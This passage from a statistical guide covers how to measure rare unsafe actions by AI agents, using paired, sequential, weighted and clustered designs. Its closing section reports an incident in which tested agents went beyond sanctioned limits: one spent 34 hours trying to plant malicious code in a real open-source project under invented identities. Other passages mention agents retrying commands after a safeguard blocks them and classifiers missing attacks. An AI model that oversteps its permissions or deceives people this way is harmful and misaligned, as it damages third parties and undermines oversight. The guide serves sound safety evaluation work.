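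Planning fewer comparisons is often better than collecting enough decisions to compare every pair. *Workerville* (2026), which tests agents under different organisational conditions, has at least ten configurations and so at least 45 possible pairs. It tests only planned contrasts, with Holm's correction within each table. In one contrast, with about 1,000 tasks, the measured rate rose from 4.3% to 51.1%, a difference that would remain significant after any standard correction.

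In tests for harm, correcting for multiple comparisons makes false alarms rarer but also makes real harm harder to detect, which may be the worse error for a safety team. A developer should correct when claiming that one of several layers reduces unsafe commands, because chance alone could make a layer look effective. If a layer appears to increase unsafe commands, it is more cautious to report the uncorrected p-value alongside the corrected one, state the number of comparisons, and run a larger test of that one difference.

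## Test designs that need fewer decisions

The sample sizes for comparisons assume that a tester collects separate decisions for each arm, gives every decision equal weight and fixes the number in advance. Dropping any of these assumptions can reduce the number of decisions needed, but each reduction depends on a condition that the tester has to check.

### Running the same cases through both configurations

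In a paired design, the tester runs each case through both configurations, so each case has one of four outcomes. In this invented example with 300 cases, the rate is 5% without the layer and 2.3% with it:

| | Unsafe with the layer | Safe with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without the layer | 6 | 9 |
| Safe without the layer | 1 | 284 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 10 cases on which the configurations disagree, called discordant pairs, because the 290 on which they agree don't show which configuration is safer. If the layer has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either configuration. The chance that at least 9 of the 10 favour the layer is then 11/1,024, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.021. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.13 for the same totals.

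Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both configurations fail on the same cases, and pairing removes the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. On a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 12 points to 8. Also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang measured correct answers, which are far more common than unsafe commands.

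For rare events, the gain from pairing depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose a layer cuts the unsafe-command rate from 1% to 0.5%. If it stops half of the unsafe commands and causes no new ones, every case that fails with the layer also fails without it. Discordant pairs, where only one of the two runs fails, then make up 0.5% of cases, and all of them favour the layer. A significant result in McNemar's test requires at least six such pairs, and about 1,580 cases give an 80% chance of getting them. If the two runs instead fail on unrelated cases, the tester needs about 4,700 cases, the same number as in each arm of an unpaired test. Pairing doesn't help in the running example, because 3 unsafe commands against 0 give at most three discordant pairs and a p-value of 0.25.

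### Two studies that used McNemar's test

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested safety layers for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The benchmark has 313 cases, and the paired comparisons use 117 of them, all forbidden commands in disguise, for example with a file path written in an unusual form. The p-values in the table follow from the counts:

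| Comparison | Commands permitted, before and after | Discordant pairs | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, then a rule-based gate | 115 and 51 | 64 to 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Rule-based gate, then the full set of checks | 51 and 36 | 15 to 0 | 0.00006 |
| Full set of checks, then an added sandbox | 36 and 9 | 27 to 0 | 0.00000001 |

The second row shows the value of pairing most clearly, because Fisher's unpaired test gives a p-value of only about 0.06 for 51 against 36. But a layer that only adds refusals will almost never do worse within a pair, so a small p-value from the paired test mostly confirms that the layer refused something, and the size of the reduction is more informative.

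These counts also come from verdicts rather than real executions, and the last row relies on a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing therefore ran some of the commands for real, with the sandbox on and off. Of 88 valid pairs, 45 commands executed only with the sandbox off, and none executed only with it on (p = 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴). The sandbox thus prevented 51% of these commands from executing (95% interval about 40% to 62%). A paired test of real commands needs a safe place to run the unprotected arm. In Jing's first attempt, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file.

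The real runs also show why comparing totals isn't enough. The modelled sandbox let through 9 of 117 commands (7.7%) and the real one 5 of 66 (7.6%), but these are different sets. On the same 66 commands, the modelled sandbox's rate was only 3.0%. Of the 94 commands that Jing reran, five took effect, but none of them were among the five that the model predicted.

Jing didn't use a paired test to compare the layers with three language models restrained only by a prompt, because the models were tested on a different sample of 150 cases. Variation between runs also limits pairing. At the setting meant to minimise randomness, five runs of the same case on these models agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, so even running one configuration twice would produce discordant pairs. A tester can avoid this by recording each proposed command once and showing it to both layers, but that doesn't show what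 the agent would do after a refusal.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four models with versions that other developers had modified to refuse less. Each model attempted 30 security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five random seeds, which gave 150 pairs per comparison. The study measured task success, not safety.

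| Model | Successes, original | Successes, modified | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 21 | 0.000011 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 16 | 0.000031 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0 | 0.06 (calculated from the counts) |

Pairing didn't lower the p-value for the larger Gemma model. The paired p-value fits 21 discordant pairs against 1, so the two versions never succeeded on the same task and seed, and Fisher's unpaired test gives an even smaller p-value. The five runs of a task aren't independent, and when David and Gervais tested by task instead of by run, the Gemma p-values rose to 0.024 and 0.032. The modified Gemma models were also better at ordinary coding, so even a significant paired difference didn't show that safety training was the cause.

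In the study, the modified Gemma 26B took at least one unsafe action in 8 of 150 runs (5.3%), and the original took none. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.008 if the runs are treated as independent.

Paired data can also show how two safety layers would work together. In Anthropic's comparison of human approval with its classifier, human testers and the classifier reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Both blocked 137 of them, only the classifier blocked 800, only the testers blocked 6, and neither blocked 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands, but they missed 10.4%. Adding human review would have reduced the classifier's misses from 116 to 110.

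### Measuring proposals and misses separately

The unsafe-command rate is the number of unsafe proposals per decision multiplied by the miss rate. A tester can measure the first factor in ordinary use and the second on a separate collection of unsafe proposals. Suppose the agent proposes 50 unsafe commands in 5,000 natural decisions, and the layer stops all of a separate set of 600 unsafe proposals. The tester calculates a bound for each factor, splitting the 5% allowance for error into 2.5% for each. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most 5%, and if both hold, their product is a valid bound on the unsafe-command rate.

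As GS and colleagues note, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for k failures in N trials is a quantile of the Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The 97.5% quantiles here are:

| Factor | Count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed unsafe commands per decision | 50 of 5,000 | 1.32% |
| Miss rate | 0 of 600 | 0.61% |
| Product | | 0.008% |

Reaching the same bound directly would take about 37,000 decisions with no unsafe command executed. The saving comes entirely from the extra proposals. If the tester had only the 5,000 natural decisions, and the layer stopped all 50 unsafe proposals, the direct bound would be 0.06%. Collecting 600 unsafe proposals in ordinary use would take about 60,000 decisions.

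Further testing should focus on the miss rate. Doubling the 600 proposals halves the final bound from 0.0081% to 0.004%, while doubling the natural decisions, with the same share of unsafe proposals, lowers it only to 0.0075%. Splitting the allowance unevenly, with 0.5% for proposals and 4.5% for misses, lowers the bound to 0.0073% with the original data, but the tester has to choose the split before seeing the results.

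The 600 proposals must represent the unsafe proposals that arise in use. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 95% interval for the first rate is about 8% to 30%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. In another test, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading that as the rate on real traffic.

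The design also assumes that the agent doesn't change its behaviour after a refusal. But Claude Code lets the agent try again after a block, up to three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a layer misses 5% of attempts and the agent tries three independent variants of an unsafe command, the chance that at least one gets through is 14%. The tester should therefore count proposals with the layer on, to include retries. The separate set must also contain retries, because a command rewritten after a refusal may be harder to catch.

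### Re-testing a changed agent from its logs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, reused logs of earlier runs to measure what happens when agents retry. Their agent worked in a sandbox where a second model scored the risk of every command, and the logged configuration ran all commands regardless of score. They asked how much harm would remain if a new gate refused high-scoring commands and let the agent try again. They counted an episode as harmful if it included at least one command that broke the sandbox's policy.

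The method replays each logged episode under the new rule until it reaches the first command the rule would treat differently. If there is no such command, the logged outcome stands. If the rule would end the episode there, only the harm up to that point counts. If the agent would carry on after a refusal, the log has no record of what would happen next, so the tester restores a saved copy of the sandbox from just before that command and runs only the rest of the episode.

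With a log of 7,200 episodes, the share of episodes with harm was:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have given the lower end of each range. For gate 2, this would have missed more than a third of the harm in the live test.

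Zhao and colleagues had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if the 95% upper bound on harm was at most 25% and the lower bound on task success was at least 37%. They couldn't decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live tests led to the same decisions. The reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions. But they worked out that test's size afterwards, and the comparison leaves out the agent calls used to produce the original log.

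Reruns are efficient because they concern only part of the total:

harm = harm already settled by the log + share of episodes left open × harm rate in those episodes

For gate 1, about 10% of episodes were open, so an error of 10 percentage points in their harm rate changes the total by only 1 point.

The method assumes that only the gate changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate it. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the prompt, the agent gave up more often than the replay predicted. When they replaced the model, replay didn't work at all, since the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes. A developer who changes the model therefore has to rerun the episodes from the start or find another source of evidence.

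Restored runs may also differ slightly from live ones, and extra reruns don't remove that error. In all four settings where Zhao and colleagues used reruns, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. An error of that size hardly matters for a limit of 25%, but it is at least as large as a limit of 0.1%.

### Over-sampling hazardous cases

A test drawn from ordinary use may contain few hazardous cases. The tester can deliberately include more of them and correct for this afterwards. This is importance weighting, and the weight of each decision is

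weight = share of such cases in use ÷ share of such cases in the test

Suppose 1% of decisions in use are hazardous, and the tester collects 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 ordinary decisions. Each hazardous decision has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the agent executes 20 unsafe commands in the hazardous cases and none in the ordinary ones, the raw rate is 1%, but the weighted rate is

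(20 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 2,000 = 0.02%

In 2,000 natural decisions, the tester would expect only 0.4 unsafe commands, too few for a useful estimate.

The upper bound on the overall rate is about 0.4%, far above the estimate of 0.02%. With the allowance for error split equally between the two groups, the hazardous cases contribute at most 0.03 percentage points, but the ordinary ones could contribute 0.36, because 1,000 clean decisions don't rule out a rate just below 0.37%. A single unsafe command among the ordinary cases would raise the estimate to 0.12%. Over-sampling hazardous cases supports a low bound only if the tester has good evidence that ordinary cases are safe, for example because the agent has only read access in them. The tester also has to know the true share of hazardous cases. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate roughly doubles.

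Researchers apply the same idea to a model's outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model, which should produce harmful answers more often, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. The method requires a second model that can produce every answer the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) creates the second model by changing the original's parameters. If the original has a 0.01% chance of issuing an unsafe command and the altered model has a 10% chance, 1,000 samples from the altered model contain about 100 unsafe commands on average, compared with 0.1 from the original.

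The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it can be too low in most tests. Suppose half of the original model's risk comes from one kind of command that the second model issues only once in a million samples. Most tests would include no such commands, so their estimates would be about half the true rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It samples from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, based on the model's internal signals. In the paper's experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

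*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports substantial savings from one method that uses a second model, but notes that the method estimates the chance of harm for a fixed prompt. For an agent, that is the risk in one situation. The tester still needs a representative set of situations and, for long tasks, a way to reproduce how files and tools respond to each command.

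### Why repeated looks cause false findings

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a tester wants to show that a configuration's unsafe-command rate is below 1%, but the true rate is 1%. Tests of 299, 473, 628 and 773 decisions, which allow at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 unsafe commands respectively, would each pass this configuration at most 5% of the time. A tester who checks at each of these sizes and stops at the first pass has about an 11% chance of passing it.

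The same happens when a tester compares two arms. If the layer has no effect and counts are large, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time, and ten checks about 19%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the sample size was chosen in advance.

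The simplest correction divides the allowance for error equally among a planned number of checks. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and a test with no unsafe commands then needs 437 decisions at the first check, instead of 299, to show that the rate is below the 1% limit.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester check after every decision. It needs two rates, such as a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.05%, and tracks

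ratio = probability of the results at 0.05% ÷ probability of the results at 0.1%

The ratio starts at 1. Each safe decision multiplies it by about 1.0005, and each unsafe command halves it. The configuration passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2. With these boundaries, a configuration whose unsafe-command rate is at the limit passes at most 5% of the time, and one at the expected rate fails at most 20% of the time.

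A configuration with no unsafe commands passes after about 6,000 decisions, and each unsafe command adds nearly 1,400 to that number. A configuration fails if it produces three unsafe commands in the first 900 decisions. The test takes about 15,000 decisions on average if the true rate of unsafe commands equals the expected rate, and about 8,500 if it equals the limit. The fixed-size plan for the same two rates needs about 19,400. A single test can run longer than the fixed-size plan, so the budget should allow for extra decisions.

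*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contrasts Wald's test, which fixes its stopping rule in advance, with newer methods that let the tester stop at any time. Many of these methods use e-values, running measures of evidence that are unlikely to ever become large if the hypothesis being tested is true. The ratio above is an e-value. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore pause or extend the test without invalidating a pass. A poor guess for the expected rate makes the test slower, but a pass is still valid.

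This flexibility requires few extra decisions if the expected rate is well below the limit. With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.1%, a configuration passes after about 330 decisions with no unsafe commands, 590 with one and 840 with two. The corresponding fixed tests need 299, 473 and 628.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every decision, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. A tester can then stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing and certifies the system if the whole interval is below the limit, or stops and rejects it if the whole interval is above.

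The choice of sequence matters a great deal for rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one, which extends the observed rate after n trials by this amount in each direction:

√(ln(2 ÷ δₙ) ÷ (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

Here δ is the total allowed chance of error, such as 5%, and δₙ is the part assigned to trial n. The parts add up to δ even if the test never ends.

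For 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions, this gives an upper bound of 16%, compared with 1.0% for a test of fixed size. Getting the bound below 1% would take nearly 140,000 clean decisions. The formula is valid, but its interval is no narrower when the observed rate is close to zero, because it allows for as much random variation as a rate of 50% would produce. It was designed for testing explanations of a model's internal workings, where rates need not be so low. For unsafe commands, a tester should choose a sequence based on the binomial distribution, or use the likelihood ratio above to test only whether the rate is below a limit.

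### Stopping after a set number of unsafe commands

The power of a comparison depends on the number of unsafe commands, so the tester can fix that number instead of the number of decisions. The tester alternates between the two arms and stops when the arm without the layer reaches, say, six unsafe commands. If the layer has no effect, the chance that the first six unsafe commands all occur in the arm without it is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, which is below the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in each direction.

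If the baseline rate is 1% and the layer stops everything, this test takes about 600 decisions per arm on average and always ends in a significant result. The fixed-size test needs about 790 per arm and succeeds only 80% of the time. To allow for unsafe commands with the layer, the tester chooses a higher stopping number:

| Unsafe commands without the layer at the stop | Most allowed with the layer | Chance of passing if the layer has no effect |
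|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 3 | 1.8% |

An event-driven test is especially useful when nobody knows the baseline rate. If a tester plans for 1% and the rate turns out to be 0.5%, a fixed-size test will probably be too small, but an event-driven test will run for about twice as long. At 0.1%, six unsafe commands take about 6,000 decisions per arm, so the tester should set a maximum number of decisions in advance and treat the result as inconclusive if the test reaches it.

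Dividing the number of unsafe commands by the number of decisions tends to overestimate the baseline rate, because the test always ends on an unsafe command. Subtracting 1 from both numbers removes this bias. If the sixth unsafe command occurs at decision 600, the corrected estimate is 5 ÷ 599, or 0.83%, instead of 1%.

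## Decisions that are not independent of one another

The bounds and sample sizes above assume that decisions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Kaur also requires the clean results on the claims ladder to come from "approximately independent" trials. Tests of agents often don't meet this condition, and 3,000 decisions may then provide no more information than a few hundred.

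Decisions most often depend on one another because testers repeat scenarios. A tester who has 300 scenarios and wants 3,000 decisions can run each scenario ten times, but an agent that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again. Commands within an episode also share a task, a history and often a plan, so an agent that has decided to clear a disk may issue several unsafe deletions in a row. Prompts written from one template may differ only in their file names.

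Testers sometimes lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, which makes repeated runs even more alike. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, so ten runs of a scenario may be nearly identical. Jing's repeated runs showed that some differences can remain.

A low temperature can also bias the rate. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of an unsafe command and a 70% chance of a safe one, and the choice depends on a single word. At temperature zero, the agent always chooses the safe command, so the tester records a rate of 0% instead of 30%. In a true-or-false example from Miller, temperature zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

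One cause can link all the decisions in a test. If a model detects that it is being tested and becomes cautious throughout, every clean decision reflects that one change in behaviour. Kaur argues that this limits how much can be learned from the test, however many prompts it contains.

In the running example, the 300 decisions in each arm might come from 50 episodes of six decisions each. If all 3 unsafe commands without the layer occurred in one episode, the comparison is one bad episode in 50 against none in 50. If the layer had no effect, a single bad episode would fall in the arm without it half the time.

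### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of decisions that have something in common, such as a scenario, an episode or a template. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ (rho), is the correlation between the outcomes of two decisions from the same cluster. If the overall unsafe-command rate is p, then for two such decisions

chance that both are unsafe = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

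Dividing by p gives the chance that the second decision is unsafe when the first was, which is p + ρ(1 − p). When unsafe commands are rare, this is close to ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, a rerun of a scenario that produced an unsafe command has about an even chance of producing another.

The number of unsafe commands in a cluster of m decisions has the variance

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

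The first term is the binomial variance, and the second comes from the correlated pairs. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent decisions that would estimate the rate equally well.

With 300 scenarios, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 3,000 decisions are then worth about 545. By the rule of three, a test with no unsafe commands gives an upper bound of about 0.55%, not 0.1%. Other values of ρ give:

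| ρ | Design effect | Effective decisions | Upper bound if none is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 330 | 0.90% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.99% |

Running the same scenarios more times soon adds little information. The effective number of decisions per scenario can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.5, 300 scenarios provide at most as much information as 600 independent decisions, however many times each is run.

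A tester who plans to repeat scenarios should multiply the required number of decisions by the design effect. With ten runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 16,500 clean decisions, from 1,650 scenarios, instead of 2,995. Repeating still makes sense if scenarios are expensive to write and cheap to run. Survey statisticians faced the same choice between visiting more villages and interviewing more people in each, and their formula for the cheapest number of runs per scenario is

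m = √[(cost of a new scenario ÷ cost of a run) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

If a new scenario costs nine times as much as a run and ρ is 0.5, the best choice is three runs of each.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. Miller compared standard errors that allow for clusters with ordinary ones on three question-answering tests, using Anthropic's models. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect:

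| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions about each passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (each question in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (several questions about each passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

With ten versions of each question, the MGSM figure implies a ρ of about 0.28. These tests score correct answers, so they don't show what ρ would be for unsafe commands, and ρ varies too much between them to assume a standard value.

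### Why the effective sample size is only a heuristic

The design effect describes the variance of the estimated rate, but the chance of a test with no unsafe commands also depends on how the risk is spread over the scenarios. Different spreads with the same ρ can give different upper bounds.

The beta-binomial model makes the spread explicit. It gives each scenario its own unsafe-command rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The average rate is then a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). A ρ of 0.5 means that a + b = 1, and the chance that ten runs of one scenario are all clean is

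(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10)

For small p, this is about 1 − 2.93p. Over 300 scenarios, the chance of a clean test falls to 5% when p is about 0.34%, so that is the upper bound. Two more extreme spreads give bounds on either side of it:

| Spread of the risk, with a ρ of about 0.5 | Upper bound for 300 clean scenarios, ten runs each |
|---|---|
| A few scenarios fail half the time and the rest never do | 0.50% |
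| Rates follow a beta distribution | 0.34% |
| Half the risk is in scenarios that always fail, and half is spread evenly over the others | 0.18% |

The design effect gave 0.55%, which is higher than all three. For rare events and equal clusters, it always overestimates when the test is clean, provided that ρ is right. So the heuristic is reasonable for a quick safety calculation, and the main risk is using a value of ρ that is too low.

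### Clustered standard errors and resampling by task

Other methods use the clusters in the data directly and don't need a value of ρ in advance. To calculate a clustered standard error, the tester scores each decision 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and subtracts the overall rate from each score. The tester then adds up these differences within each cluster and squares each cluster's total:

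standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) ÷ number of decisions

If decisions in a cluster tend to go wrong together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. As Miller explains, a cluster whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as one observation. The formula also works when clusters differ in size.

Clustering the standard errors doesn't solve the problem of small counts. Suppose 3 of the 3,000 decisions are unsafe and all 3 come from runs of the same scenario. The ordinary standard error is 0.06 percentage points and the clustered one is 0.10, so the clustered 95% interval runs from −0.1% to 0.3%. One bad scenario in 300 is too little evidence for an upper bound as low as 0.3% on scenarios the agent hasn't seen. Counting that scenario as one event in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.6%.

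Resampling by task is a version of the bootstrap. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) used it in a test of agents that do office work with files, websites and other tools. They made 328 cases by adding harmful instructions to 76 ordinary tasks. They turned one task, which asks the agent to write a manual, into three cases by putting the instructions in an uploaded file, a web page or an add-on skill.

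The study tested 20 configurations, pairing each of five language models with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's instructions, tools and permissions. Each configuration ran every case once, for 6,560 runs in total. In 4,461 runs (68%), the agent attempted or carried out something the case prohibited.

Because cases from one task aren't independent, Zhou and colleagues drew 76 tasks at random with replacement and kept every run from each. They did this 5,000 times and computed their intervals from the spread of the results. For a single configuration with a rate of 68%, treating the 328 cases as independent would give a margin of about 5 points either way. If all cases from a task had the same outcome, the margin would be about 10 points. Resampling whole tasks estimates where the margin falls between these two, based on how similar the outcomes within each task are.

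The intervals that Zhou and colleagues report include some of the variation between repeated runs, although they caution that the intervals reflect only the choice of tasks. Wang divides the noise in a test into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the different answers a model gives to the same question. A single run per question already contains both. Without repeated runs, however, Zhou and colleagues can't separate the variation between runs from the differences between cases.

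They also checked how their results change if every task has equal weight. In the main analysis, a task with ten cases counts ten times as much as a task with one. The choice of weighting affects what the rate means as well as how precise it is.

### A clean test gives no estimate of the correlation

When no decision is unsafe, clustered standard errors and resampling by task give an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does. Such data also can't show whether unsafe commands would come in clusters.

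With only a few unsafe commands, ρ is still hard to estimate. If 3 unsafe commands in 3,000 decisions all come from one scenario, a simple estimate of ρ is 0.22, because for each unsafe run, 2 of the scenario's other 9 runs are also unsafe. If they come from three different scenarios, the estimate is about 0. Moving two unsafe commands to other scenarios therefore raises the effective sample size from about 1,000 to 3,000.

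The layer may change ρ, so a value estimated from the arm without the layer, where unsafe commands are more common, may not apply to the arm with it. A rule that blocks one kind of command every time lowers ρ by removing the scenarios that always fail and leaving those that fail occasionally. A layer that fails to block one kind of command could raise ρ by leaving only scenarios that fail every time.

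The conservative fallback is to count scenarios instead of decisions. A scenario counts as unsafe if any of its runs is unsafe, and 300 clean scenarios give an upper bound of 1.0%, the same as if each had been run once. This bound holds for any value of ρ. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the unsafe-command rate can't be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe run, so a bound on the share is also a bound on the rate. When episodes differ greatly in length, the rate can be higher than the share, because one long unsafe episode may contain a large part of all decisions, so it is clearer to state the bound as a share of episodes.

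If a configuration in AGENTS4D had recorded no unsafe runs, the upper bound on its unsafe rate would have been 0.9% counting by case and 3.9% counting by task. The 3.9% bound is the one to publish unless there is good evidence that cases from the same task are nearly independent.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit to count depends on the claim. If a regulator names 300 hazards and asks only how the agent handles those, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are public. All 3,000 runs then count, and the upper bound on the average rate over those 300 scenarios is 0.1%, provided that runs of the same scenario don't affect each other. For a claim about scenarios the agent will meet later, the upper bound depends on how many scenarios the tester sampled. If the 300 scenarios come from 20 templates, the cautious count is 20, which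 gives an upper bound of 14%.

Dividing a count of prompts by a count of responses can make a test look more precise than it is. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses scored per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an upper bound of 2.8%. Dividing the 4 flagged prompts by 1,640 responses gives 0.24%, but that is the response rate only if each flagged prompt had exactly one bad response. If all five responses to each flagged prompt were bad, the response rate would be 20 out of 1,640, or 1.2%. The count of flagged prompts alone doesn't show where between 0.24% and 1.2% the response rate falls.

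Counting a scenario as unsafe if any of its runs is unsafe discards too much information for a comparison. If runs are independent and 1% are unsafe, almost 10% of scenarios will have at least one unsafe run in ten, and that share is a poor measure of how often each scenario fails. It is better to calculate the share of unsafe runs for each scenario under each configuration, subtract one from the other, and analyse the 300 differences. This keeps the benefit of pairing, which makes use of the correlation within a scenario, without treating ten reruns as ten new scenarios. Miller warns that a standard error calculated by pooling all the repeated answers is invalid.

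Repeated runs often help more when comparing two configurations on the same scenarios than when bounding one rate. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise (variation between runs on the same question) usually exceeds data noise (variation from the choice of questions). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise was about twice as large. Averaging several runs reduces it, which makes the comparison more precise without new questions. When unsafe commands are rare, most scenarios would show no difference between the configurations, so repeated runs could help much less.

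### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case in August 2026 in which it matters a great deal whether one counts runs or actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a hacking challenge on two simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

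Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the 17 occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Actions per 100 runs | 40 | 6 | 0 |
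| Runs with at least one | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| 95% interval for that share | 10% to 36% | 0.1% to 15% | 0% to 8% |

Across all models, there were 16 actions per 100 runs, but only 8% of runs contained any. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one agent's sustained activity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) recounts that this agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities, sent files to the project's maintainers, and replaced the code when someone objected. If the 17 actions had been spread at random across Mythos 5's runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did.

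One model's rate is about seven times the other's whether we count actions or runs, but the evidence for a difference is much weaker when we count runs. If all 19 actions were independent, the two-sided p-value for a split of 17 to 2 would be about 0.002. Fisher's test on the runs, 9 of 43 against 1 of 35, gives a p-value of 0.02. The two run rates differ by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 33 points.

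Even the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and AISI found that later agents did reuse them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so one model's runs affected the other's. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within bounds without what earlier agents had left behind, the p-value would rise to 0.07. Clustering standard errors by model or by run wouldn't correct for this, so the tester has to prevent it by isolating the runs.

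Runs can also behave similarly without any contact. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), four Mythos 5 runs separately made attack tools on their own machines reachable from the internet. These runs shared a model and a task, so their similarity is better evidence of how Mythos 5 approaches this challenge than of how it behaves in general.

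The comparison between models is also weak because, in some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI doesn't present the figures as a comparison, and The Hacker News points out that nothing shows the two models were tested under matching conditions. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on the rate, above the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

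The run is a reasonable unit of analysis for a claim about this challenge, provided the analysis allows for contact between agents. The test contains only two simulated networks, so more runs on them would hardly help support a claim about hacking tasks in general. AISI therefore says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

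## Labelling errors and test cases unlike real use
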